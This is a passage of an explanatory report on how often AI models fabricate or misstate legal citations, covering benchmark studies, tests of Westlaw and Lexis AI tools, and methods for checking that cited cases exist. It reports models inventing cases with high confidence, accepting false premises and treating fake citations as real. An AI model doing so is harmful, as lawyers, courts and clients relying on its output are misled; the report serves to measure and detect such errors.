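It isn't clear why the rate rose. Newer models cite more cases per document, and the cases are less famous and so harder to verify. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited over 500 times in later cases, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o release. But the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases of all, and one of them made the fewest errors of any release, so obscurity alone does not explain the rise.

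These rates cover only the crudest errors. Howe's brief in *Farris*, which misstated real decisions, would have had an error rate of zero. But the prompts came from filings that already contained errors, so models may do better on an ordinary mix of legal work.

Language models also do much worse when they cannot choose what to cite. In a draft, a model can use the cases it knows. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) has about 24,000 test items built from 1,000 American court opinions, and even the strongest models score below 7 out of 100 when they have to recover one particular citation from memory.

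*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models, including some of the newest, on 500 questions from Thai court decisions. Answering from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of statutes, all of which existed. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. The worst performer, a small NVIDIA model that anyone can download, invented 53% of the sections it cited. These rates exclude citations that could not be confirmed or ruled out using the statute database, such as sections of a repealed law whose text it lacked.

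The best models have therefore almost stopped inventing Thai statutes, but that doesn't show how often they would invent American cases. Sections of a statute are numbered in sequence, so a wrong guess is often the number of a real section. A guessed volume and page rarely match the guessed case name.

### From one citation to a whole document

A court sanctions a lawyer for a document, so the risk per document matters more to a reader than the rate per citation. If each citation has a probability *p* of being bad, and the citations are independent, then the chance that a document with *n* citations contains at least one bad one is

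1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 15 citations and GPT-4o's best rate, this gives 1 − 0.9877¹⁵, or about 17%. With GPT-5.1's rate, it gives about 64%. Fifteen citations is realistic. Assuming each model answered each prompt once, the models in the experiment averaged about 11 citations per document, and newer models wrote more.

| Citations in the document | Risk at 1.23% per citation | Risk at 6.57% per citation |
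|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 29% |
| 15 | 17% | 64% |
| 30 | 31% | 87% |

A long document from the better model is about as risky as a short one from the worse model. A developer could cut the error rate per citation by four fifths and still leave users no safer if the new model cited six times as many cases.

The formula assumes that one bad citation doesn't make others more likely. In practice errors cluster, as they did in *Mata* and *Couvrette*. Dahl and colleagues' results suggest that this is partly because models are much more accurate about some courts and periods than others.

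Suppose that half of all documents concern familiar law, where 0.5% of citations are bad, and half concern obscure law, where 12.64% are. The average is still 6.57%, but the share of 15-citation documents with at least one bad citation falls from 64% to 47%. The risk is 7% for documents on familiar law and 87% for those on obscure law. The 64% figure therefore probably overstates the average risk and understates the risk for someone with an unusual case. Because bad citations cluster in some documents, a reader who finds one should expect more.

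Different models tend to make the same legal errors, so asking a second chatbot is a weak check on the first. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

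### Nonexistent law and wrong law

In the same Colombian study, the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. The 15 models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, also wrote free-text answers without internet access. Manrique and colleagues had another language model sort the 5,140 legal provisions cited in a sample of these answers. It marked 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real but wrong for the question, and 1.6% as nonexistent. The error rate is therefore 1.6% if only nonexistent provisions count, and 46.8% if real but wrong ones count too. The larger figure depends on the judgment of a language model. Legal experts who scored some of the answers blind ranked the models in much the same order, though that doesn't confirm each label.

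The Thai results have a similar gap. When the best models could search the statutes, the court had relied on only 39% to 61% of the sections they cited. Akarajaradwong and colleagues rightly do not treat the rest as errors, because a section can be relevant even if the court did not mention it. In answers that cited all of the court's sections and at least as many others, 78% of the extra sections came from the same act as one of the court's. The true rate of wrong citations must be between almost zero and about half, a range too wide to be much use to someone checking a brief.

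Researchers also use the same word for different errors. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three free models which article governs a given matter under either the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, or Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The study counts citing a real but wrong article as fabrication. On direct questions, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time about the GDPR and "fabricated" 60% to 77% of their answers about the Saudi law. On Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one.

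That is still a bad result for anyone who relies on the answer, and it is hard to spot. Asking in Arabic or English made little difference, so the likely cause is how much text about each law the training data contained. The models gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for 91% of the fabricated citations. They accepted a false premise in 19% of 52 answers. Because of usage limits, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned answers, and the figures for some types of question are based on very few answers.

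### The same answers, three different rates

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3 Opus on 21 essay questions from Japan's bar exam. Each model answered every question with three kinds of prompt, for a total of 189 answers. A law graduate then checked every mention of a statute or an earlier court decision. A mention counted as a hallucination if its name or number did not match a real source, or if it misquoted the source.

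Of the 441 mentions of precedents in the essays, 295 (66.9%) were hallucinations, as were 381 (14.8%) of the 2,575 mentions of statutes. The pooled rate is 22.4%, which is low mainly because the models mentioned statutes about six times as often as precedents. The gap between precedents and statutes is a further reason not to apply the Thai results to case law. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and only one person labelled the mentions, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gap.

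A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it cites very little. With the plainest prompt, o3 made 681 mentions in 21 essay answers and got 34.7% of them wrong, or about 11 errors per answer. GPT-4o made 103 mentions and got 11.7% wrong, fewer than one error per answer. But the law faculty members who graded the essays gave o3 an average of 29.8 points out of 100 and GPT-4o 16.2, so choosing by hallucination rate alone would mean picking the model that wrote the worse essays. Supplying the text of the relevant statutes cut o3's rate to 22.8%.

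### Gaps in the records

The measured rate of fabricated citations depends on how complete the records used to check them are. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, asked four commercial models 100 questions each about Ukrainian law. A program extracted the statute articles from the answers and looked them up in a registry of articles that Ukrainian courts had cited. When the registry drew on about 467,000 citations in court decisions, the models' measured hallucination rates were 15% to 21%. Ten weeks later, the registry drew on 331 million citations, and the measured rates for the same answers fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

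To test whether coverage alone could explain the drop, Ovcharov simulated randomly thinning the large registry to the size of the small one. Articles that courts seldom cite disappeared first, and the simulation reproduced the original scores to within about two percentage points. Family and labour law had looked like the models' weakest subjects only because the small registry held few articles from those codes.

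A separate database of statute texts showed that the large registry was more reliable. The small registry had flagged 54 articles in the answers of a fifth system, and all 54 were real. They included the war crimes provisions that Ukrainian courts have been using since 2022. The large registry flagged four articles. Two were invented, including Article 1522 of the Civil Code, which ends at Article 1308, and one was a real article that no court decision in the registry had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the last, Article 261 of the Labour Code, which Ukraine appears to have repealed. A lookup cannot distinguish a repealed article from an invented one, though a lawyer would treat them as different mistakes.

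With the fuller registry, the four models also differed very little. Their ranking changed between registries, and with only 100 questions neither ranking was statistically reliable.

American records have gaps too. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about 10%, mostly because they used Westlaw or LexisNexis numbers. That share is higher than GPT-5.1's error rate of 6.57%. Liu and colleagues could have mislabeled many real cases as hallucinations if they had counted every case missing from CourtListener as invented, without also searching Westlaw.

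### Questions to ask of a published rate

Three questions cover most of the ways in which a rate can mislead:

- What counted as an error? A rate may cover only sources that do not exist, or also real sources that do not support the point. It may treat a refusal as a success, a failure or neither.
- Out of what? The total may be citations, answers or whole documents, and it may mix statutes with cases. It also matters who chose the questions, and whether the model could choose what to cite.
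- Against which records? Someone should have checked a sample of the missing citations by hand, and should say what happened to those that nobody could settle.

Demir cites the lower hallucination rate for commercial research tools alongside the 58% rate for general-purpose models, but the difference does not measure the benefit of retrieval. Magesh and colleagues gave the commercial tools a different set of questions and also counted misgrounded answers as hallucinations. To measure what retrieval adds, a researcher would have to give both kinds of system the same questions and score them by the same rules.

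## Testing commercial legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 both began selling AI assistants that search the companies' databases before answering, and their advertising suggested that this had largely solved hallucination. In 2024 Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known independent test and found that the assistants still hallucinated. Later tests give very different impressions of such tools, largely because they measure different things.

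### What the vendors claimed

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's tool. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, said its CoCounsel assistant does not make up facts. Magesh and colleagues found no clear published evidence for any of these claims.

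As worded, the LexisNexis claim covers only "linked" citations, and it means only that the linked documents exist, not that they support the answer. Magesh and colleagues accept that the claim could be true in this narrow sense, although they mention a 2024 report that the tool, Lexis+ AI, had cited cases from 2025.

Both companies have since made more modest claims. When LexisNexis released a second version in 2024, it wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". In *Beyond chatbots*, a marketing page for its newer product CoCounsel Legal, Thomson Reuters claims only that building the product on Westlaw's content reduces the risk of hallucination.

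### How Magesh and colleagues tested the tools

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions in four groups:

- **General research (80 questions).** These included bar exam problems, well-known legal rules, and how one Supreme Court case had treated another.
- **Questions about a particular place or time (70).** One asked whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult.
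- **False premises (22).** One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.
- **Factual recall (30).** These asked who wrote an opinion, when a court decided a case, or how to cite it.

The researchers publicly registered the questions on 22 March 2024, before running the test, so that they could not pick questions to suit the results. They then put the questions to three products. Two of them, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, search cases and statutes. The third, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, searches only guidance written by the company's own lawyers.

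GPT-4 answered the same questions without retrieval, which allows a direct but imperfect comparison with answers that used retrieval. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably led it to guess at some questions it would otherwise have declined to answer.

Three people with legal expertise scored all the answers by hand as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. A fourth, who had seen the written instructions but not the earlier scores, then scored a sample of 48 answers and gave 41 of them (85.4%) the same score.

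Two scorers will sometimes agree by luck, especially when they have only three labels to choose from. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the scorers agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Magesh and colleagues report 0.77. With observed agreement of 85.4%, that implies chance agreement of about 37%, since (0.854 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.77. This is good agreement for a task that involves reading cases, but the label on any single answer is still open to some doubt.

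### Results

The last column of this table gives the share of complete answers that were hallucinations, calculated from the study's counts. It excludes incomplete answers, meaning refusals and correct answers with no citation.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
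| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but Lexis+ AI was usually right, while Ask Practical Law AI seldom gave a complete answer. When it did, the answer was wrong or badly sourced nearly half the time. When only complete answers are counted, neither of the Thomson Reuters products was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4 without document retrieval.

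With 202 questions, sampling error is about five to seven percentage points either way, much smaller than the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. Disagreement between scorers is also unlikely to explain the gap, since nearly all the disputed labels would have to favour the same product.

The number of hallucinations also varied by type of question:

| Question group | Questions | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
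|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | 16 | 27 | 11 | 34 |
| Place or time | 70 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 34 |
| False premise | 22 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Factual recall | 30 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 17 |

Retrieval seems to have helped most with factual recall, but partly because the tools often failed to answer. Ten of the questions were about when a court decided a case, the kind of lookup Magesh and colleagues use to explain the benefits of retrieval. GPT-4 got eight right without retrieval, and Lexis+ AI got seven. Westlaw's tool got none right, giving nine incomplete answers and one hallucination.

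GPT-4 also did better than Westlaw's tool on 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors of fair use. It hallucinated once, compared with nine times for Westlaw. On 20 questions about how one Supreme Court case had treated another, GPT-4 hallucinated 16 times and Westlaw five, though 13 of Westlaw's other answers were incomplete. These groups are too small to give precise rates, but they suggest that retrieval is least useful for law that appears often in a model's training data.

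Magesh and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose, partly to test the vendors' advertising claims. They do not present their error rates as estimates of how often the tools failed in ordinary use. A lawyer who mostly asked about settled law might well have seen fewer errors.

### Long answers and other causes of error

Excluding refusals, Westlaw's tool produced the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Longer answers tend to contain more statements, which increases the chance of at least one error.

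Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, measured this effect by splitting answers into individual claims. They tested eight experimental systems, not commercial products. When a system combining keyword search with GPT-5 answered questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, only 1.5% of its claims were wrong or unsupported. But its answers averaged about 18 claims each, so 20.1% of them contained at least one such claim. On questions about a national civil code, the error rate per claim was similar, at 1.2%, but answers averaged only 7.5 claims, and 8.3% of them contained at least one that was wrong or unsupported.

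Length explains only part of Westlaw's higher rate. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words per answer and made errors at the same rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained hallucinations, compared with 44% for Westlaw. This estimate is rough because it assumes errors are independent and uses average lengths. But Ask Practical Law AI wrote the shortest answers and had the highest rate of the three products by this measure, so length can't be the main cause.

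The tools also tended to fail at different stages. Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucination with the documents the tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Faulty reasoning contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool often retrieved useful documents but reasoned from them incorrectly, so better search would have helped it relatively little.

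### The dispute and the retest

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Both Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis disputed the findings, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Thomson Reuters had some reason to object, since Ask Practical Law AI cannot search case law and is a poor test of the company's ability to answer case law questions.

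After the release, Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. The researchers ran the same questions on it between 23 and 27 May and rechecked every answer they had labelled a hallucination. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the university's summary of the study, added the new results on 30 May. Westlaw's tool gave both accurate and hallucinated answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

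Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests had found a lower rate, according to a Law.com report quoted by LLRX. A different definition of hallucination or easier questions could explain some of the gap. Outsiders can't check this because the company did not publish the data, according to a legal technology blog that LLRX also quotes.

The products have changed since then, so these percentages should not be applied to current versions. LexisNexis released its second version of Lexis+ AI soon after the test and its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal in August 2025. Newer software has not eliminated this kind of error. CoCounsel produced the draft behind the false quotations in *Farris*, though one brief doesn't show how often it makes such mistakes.

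### The Vals AI study and its lawyer baseline

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) reported a more favourable result. It compared four products with practising lawyers on 200 American legal research questions, though Vals AI later dropped one question because of an error. Large law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, supplied the questions and model answers. Three products were specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), and the fourth was ChatGPT with web search.

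Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score. Another 40% was for "authoritativeness", which meant citing relevant sources that exist and are still good law. The last 10% was for being clear enough to send to a colleague or client.

The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, Counsel Stack scored 81%, Alexi and ChatGPT 80%, Midpage 79% and the lawyers 71%, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site. The specialist tools averaged 76% on sources, compared with 70% for ChatGPT.

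The lawyers came from one American firm and could use any research tool except generative AI. They received the same questions as the products and could not ask for clarification. They averaged about 23 minutes per question.

Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost marks partly because their short answers left out points that the model answers included. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofits and trade associations. The lawyers gave the basic definition and one court ruling without explaining the exceptions, and scored 18%. The AI products set out the exceptions and scored between 80% and 100%. A client who needed the exceptions would rightly prefer the longer answers. But the lawyers received fewer zeros than the products, and a zero for accuracy meant that an answer was missing or wrong in substance. Someone who plans to act on an answer without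 checking it may care more about avoiding zeros than about a higher average.

The lawyers did much better on a question about California law that used the words "sponsor" and "broker". They recognised that it concerned the sale of securities and scored 100%. Some of the AI products treated it as a real estate question, and the products' scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

The winning and losing margins in the Vals AI report are hard to reconcile with its overall result. Vals AI writes that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points and lost on others by an average of 9. Those margins would give the products an overall lead of about 21 points, roughly three times the reported lead.

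### What an average score can hide

These scores cannot be converted into hallucination rates. Vals AI gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with minor factual errors or misinterpretations could still get two. A tool that answered five questions would score 80% if four answers were perfect and one was completely wrong, or if two were perfect and three contained minor errors. Under Magesh and colleagues' rules, the hallucination rate would be 20% in the first case and 60% in the second.

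Bad citations can also have little effect on the total score. A clear and correct answer that cites one expected source and another that does not support it would get full marks for accuracy and clarity but only one point out of three for its sources. Its total would be about 73%, higher than the lawyers' average. If the unsupported citation concerned a key point, Magesh and colleagues would have called the answer a hallucination, and a lawyer who copied it into a brief could face the same trouble as Howe in *Farris*.

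The score also doesn't measure how easy an error is to notice. A tool can score badly either for reporting that it could not find the law or for confidently misstating a holding, but only the misstatement is likely to mislead anyone.

The largest vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, also did not take part, and vLex, another large research company, withdrew before publication, according to LawNext. A vLex spokesperson said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before it publishes, so the published results may lean towards products that did well. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. None of this makes the scores wrong, but they cover only four products whose makers agreed to publication and don't show how Westlaw or Lexis would have done.

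### A 2026 test of Westlaw and Lexis

The Vals AI study included only one question that required surveying the law in all 50 states, and every participant struggled with it. Vals AI expected tools built for such surveys to do much better. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested two of them, one from Westlaw and one in Lexis+ AI. Both companies advertise that the tools can finish in minutes what would take a person days or weeks.

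The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor had already compiled the answers. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%, compared with 50% for answering "yes" to every question.

Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the official compilation, but only half of its "yes" answers matched the compilation. About 69% of the "yes" answers from Lexis's tool were right, but it found only 29% of the provisions. A user can catch a false "yes" by reading the cited statute carefully, but a missed law is harder to discover because there is no citation to check. Lexis's tool was also inconsistent. On 24 questions, Afane and colleagues compared a survey of all states with requests for three states at a time, and half the answers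 changed.

The true scores may be somewhat higher, because the official answers had gaps. Afane and colleagues also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, and checked all 181 of its apparent false positives, the cases in which it seemed to have wrongly answered "yes". In 135 of them, STARA was right and the government lawyers had missed the law. Counting these answers as correct raised its accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers checked the commercial tools' apparent false positives on only three sample questions, where Westlaw's tool was right in five of 47 cases and Lexis's in three of eight.

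Westlaw's tool was also at a disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background that the other tools received. The limit is a fair criticism of the product, but it makes the comparison between the tools less even. One of the researchers, Daniel Ho, also worked on the 2024 study, so the two tests are not fully independent. A repeat by a group with no tool of its own would be useful.

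The survey tools also do a narrower job than CoCounsel Legal or Protégé, which answer open-ended questions, so these results cannot establish a hallucination rate for those products. User reports on the vendors' AI tools are less systematic. In October 2026, according to Demir, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. The defender gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might give a reasonable-sounding answer but cite a case that does not support it, and the lawyer would discover this only by reading the case.

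## Checking whether a cited case exists and says what is quoted

A reader with no legal training can catch many citation errors with a free database and some patience. The checks go in this order:

1. Look up the reporter citation (the volume, reporter and page) in a database of real decisions.
2. Compare the case name, court and year with those in the answer.
3. Open the decision at the cited page.
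4. Search the decision for the quoted words.

The first two steps need only a database entry, while the others need the text of the opinion. At any step, a real case can fail and a false citation can pass.

### Looking up the citation

CourtListener is a good place to start because it is free. Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind it, launched a lookup tool for catching invented citations in April 2024, when the database held nearly ten million citations (*Citation Lookup API*, 2024). The tool's current documentation lists 18.1 million (*Citation Lookup and Verification API*).

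The tool returns *Obergefell v. Hodges* for 576 U.S. 644 and "not found" for 1 U.S. 200. It returns two cases for "1 H. 150" because "H." can stand for more than one set of reports. Short decisions that share a printed page also share a citation. The tool does not look up statutes or law journals. In a long document, it looks up only the first 250 citations and marks the rest as too many to check, so the user has to submit those separately.

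Failing to find a case does not prove that it is invented, because the database may be incomplete, as with the Ukrainian court registry. Many real decisions never appear in a printed reporter, and lawyers cite them by a number from a commercial database, such as 2006 WL 644442 on Westlaw. The reviewer in LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) tried a checker that relies on CourtListener. It returned the same message for real cases with only a Westlaw number as for cases the reviewer had made up.

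For a citation of this kind, it helps to search for the parties' names and the docket number (the court's own number for the case), because CourtListener sometimes holds a decision without its Westlaw number. In an order that Charlotin quotes, one court ran a similar check on *Hogan v. Allstate Insurance Co.*, 2020 WL 1882334. A search for the Westlaw number found nothing, and the federal courts' electronic filing system had no case between those parties. Together, the two failures are much stronger evidence that the case does not exist than either would be alone.

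Finding the citation in another document is weaker evidence. An AI agent tested by Liu and colleagues could not find 2006 WL 644442 on CourtListener, but a web search found a federal court document that cited it, and the case was real. However, judges have also cited fabricated cases, so a mention in a court document doesn't prove the case exists.

Cases are harder to access in the United States than in some other countries. The federal courts' records system charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* suggests using Westlaw or Lexis at a law library, opening the printed reporter, or asking the clerk of the court that heard the case. In Canada, where one free database covers all the country's courts, a tribunal could reasonably describe the check as "a simple search on CanLII".

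Invented cases can also turn up in a search. Judge Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his opinion in *Mata*, and both Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded it in full, with links from its citations to other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library. They replaced the text with an image within days. Both have since occasionally linked a fake case name to the real case at the same volume and page. By June 2026 they were placing warnings above decisions that discuss such citations, 889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. A reader who finds a suspicious case in a search should therefore check that the result is the decision itself, not another opinion that discusses it as a fake.

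A chatbot cannot replace a legal database for checking citations. ICLR's *Reliable Sources of Legal Information for Litigants In Person* describes a test in which chatbots discussed a fake citation as if it were real, and some summarised what the court had supposedly decided.

### A real page with the wrong case name

One of the false citations in Liu and colleagues' study was:

*In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)

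Looking up 995 F.2d 348 on CourtListener will probably return a misleading "not found", because the tool matches only the first page of a decision. It gave the same response for 130 S. Ct. 608, a real page in *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, because that decision starts at page 599.

The reader can solve this by trying the preceding page numbers or by opening volume 995 in a library. *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* starts at page 346, according to the citation in *In re New York Asbestos Litigation* (1993), an opinion from a federal trial court in New York. A later decision published by the New York State Courts cites pages 350–351 of *Malcolm*, so page 348 must fall inside it.

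The court and year match *Malcolm*, also a 1993 Second Circuit decision, so only the name is wrong. But a genuine citation can have a name that differs from the one on record. *Malcolm* is also known as *Kranz v. National Gypsum Co.*, and abbreviations can cause mismatches too. The checker that LawSites tried rejected a genuine citation to *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice* because the name did not exactly match its records.

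Reading the start of the opinion usually resolves this. *Malcolm* is about when courts should try asbestos injury claims together. The factors it lists include whether the plaintiffs shared a worksite and had the same disease. It does not concern grand juries, so this is not another name for the same case.

The writer might still have had a real case in mind and mistyped its number. Liu and colleagues found such errors in briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, including 216 F.3d 659 for 276 F.3d 659. The Texas library therefore recommends searching for the name alone as well as the citation alone. Here that would mean looking for a 1993 Second Circuit decision called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. The name is generic, so the search may return several cases on different points. Even if one fits, nobody should rely on the citation until someone has corrected it and read the case.

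### The cited page and the quoted words

Page numbers can be hard to check because free copies of opinions often lack those of the printed reporter and may use different ones. In *Mohawk*, the phrase "institutional costs" is on page 11 of the version the Supreme Court first issued and on page 608 of the Supreme Court Reporter. In the United States Reports, the decision starts at page 100. A reader should check which edition a citation refers to before deciding that the page is wrong.

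An incorrect page number is weak evidence that a model wrote the citation. One of the older briefs cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision for a passage on page 68. If the page numbers are missing or look slightly wrong, searching for the quotation is quicker than looking it up by page.

The best search is for a few distinctive words from the middle of the quotation. Lawyers put square brackets around letters or words they have changed, as in "[u]se of prophetic examples", and dots where they have left words out. A search for the whole altered passage will fail even if the quotation is fair. Hyphens and errors in scanned text cause the same problem, so it helps to try two or three fragments.

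If none of them appears, the quotation is probably false. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive*, a plaintiff attributed a sentence about courts' "inherent power to police themselves" to the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO*, but the decision does not contain that sentence. The same search would have caught the three false quotations in *Farris*.

A successful search shows only that the words are there, not that they state the court's holding.

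### Five types of error and a test of software

These checks are repetitive, so they seem well suited to software. Liu and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with 1,300 short excerpts. They took 1,000 from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were statements of holdings that language models wrote for Dahl and colleagues' study. Liu and colleagues checked these statements against Westlaw and found that only 42 were correct.

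The errors fall into five types. The table shows how many of each type the full set contains and what share two systems found in the 390 excerpts that Liu and colleagues kept for testing.

| Type of error | Example | Number in the set | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 133 S. Ct. 1017 becomes 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 158 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | *Cinel v. Connick* becomes *Boone v. Vinson*, at the same volume and page | 189 | 100% | 83.8% |
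| Wrong pincite | Page 514 becomes page 511 | 177 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | "falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions" | 167 | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented authority | The stated holding changes its meaning | 416 | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5 worked as an agent, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one. It could look up citations on CourtListener, search the web, and open opinions and search their text. It kept a running record of which citations it had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Claude Opus 4.8 with similar tools. Both models have successors, which may do better.

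The perfect score on nonexistent citations came from an easy test. Liu and colleagues made those citations with reporters that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the California Reporter, so a checker can reject them without knowing anything about the cases. ChatGPT's citation for *Varghese* is harder to rule out because it used a real reporter and a plausible page number.

The score for misrepresented authority needs similar caution. About 258 of the 416 examples seem to come from the model-written holdings, 86% of which were wrong. A checker that marked every model-written holding as wrong would do well on this part of the test.

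Pincites were the hardest type for both systems, largely because of missing page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

### Most of the alarms were false

Overall, GPT-5 had 84.4% recall, which is the share of real errors that a checker flags. A checker could get perfect recall by flagging everything, so it also matters how many of its flags are right. That share is called precision. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

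F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5's F1 score was 55.0%. Liu and colleagues compute precision and recall from the same count of correct flags, so rearranging the formula gives the precision:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844) / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

This agrees with the 40.8% they report. About three in five of GPT-5's alarms were false.

The percentages in the table imply that the test excerpts contained 314 errors, of which GPT-5 found 265. With 40.8% precision, it must have raised about 650 flags, roughly 385 of them false. Gaps in CourtListener explain only a small part of these false flags. The excerpts contained 132 real citations that the lookup tool could not find, and GPT-5 flagged 33 of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 87 of them.

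Some of the unexpected flags were correct. The agent found more than ten typos that the briefs' human authors had missed, and Liu and colleagues added them to their answer key.

In ordinary use, a larger share of GPT-5's alarms would probably be false. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error. In a document where only seven in 100 did, GPT-5 would have fewer errors to find and more sound citations to flag by mistake. If it still flagged the same share of sound citations, only about one in seven of its alarms would be correct.

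Claude Code had higher precision than GPT-5 but lower recall. Its precision was 76.1%, its recall 62.8% and its F1 score 68.8%. It found about 197 of the 314 errors and raised about 60 false alarms. GPT-5 found 68 more errors but raised nearly five extra false alarms for each additional error it found. A lawyer about to file a brief might accept those false alarms, since dismissing one may take only a minute and a missed error can lead to a sanction. A court clerk screening hundreds of filings might prefer Claude Code because it raises fewer of them.

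The search tools mostly helped GPT-5 find more errors. Without them, its recall fell to 58.2%, but its precision fell only slightly, to 36.9%.

GPT-5 averaged 15.3 actions per excerpt, and the excerpts average about 3.5 citations, so it needed more than four actions per citation. At that rate, a brief with 100 citations would take about 440 actions. In 39.7% of runs, the agent wasted effort by looking up the same citation more than once, usually after failing to find it the first time. It reached the limit of 30 actions in 29.5% of runs, sometimes before it had checked everything.

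### Checking a claim against the full opinion

Software does much better when it already has the right document. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of a decision and one short claim about it, like the ones lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. The models had to say whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The benchmark has 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court.

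The models were right on 81% to 97% of the claims. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, though it may have had an advantage because Demir and Canbaz used it to collect the real examples they modelled the claims on. They may also have used it to write the claims.

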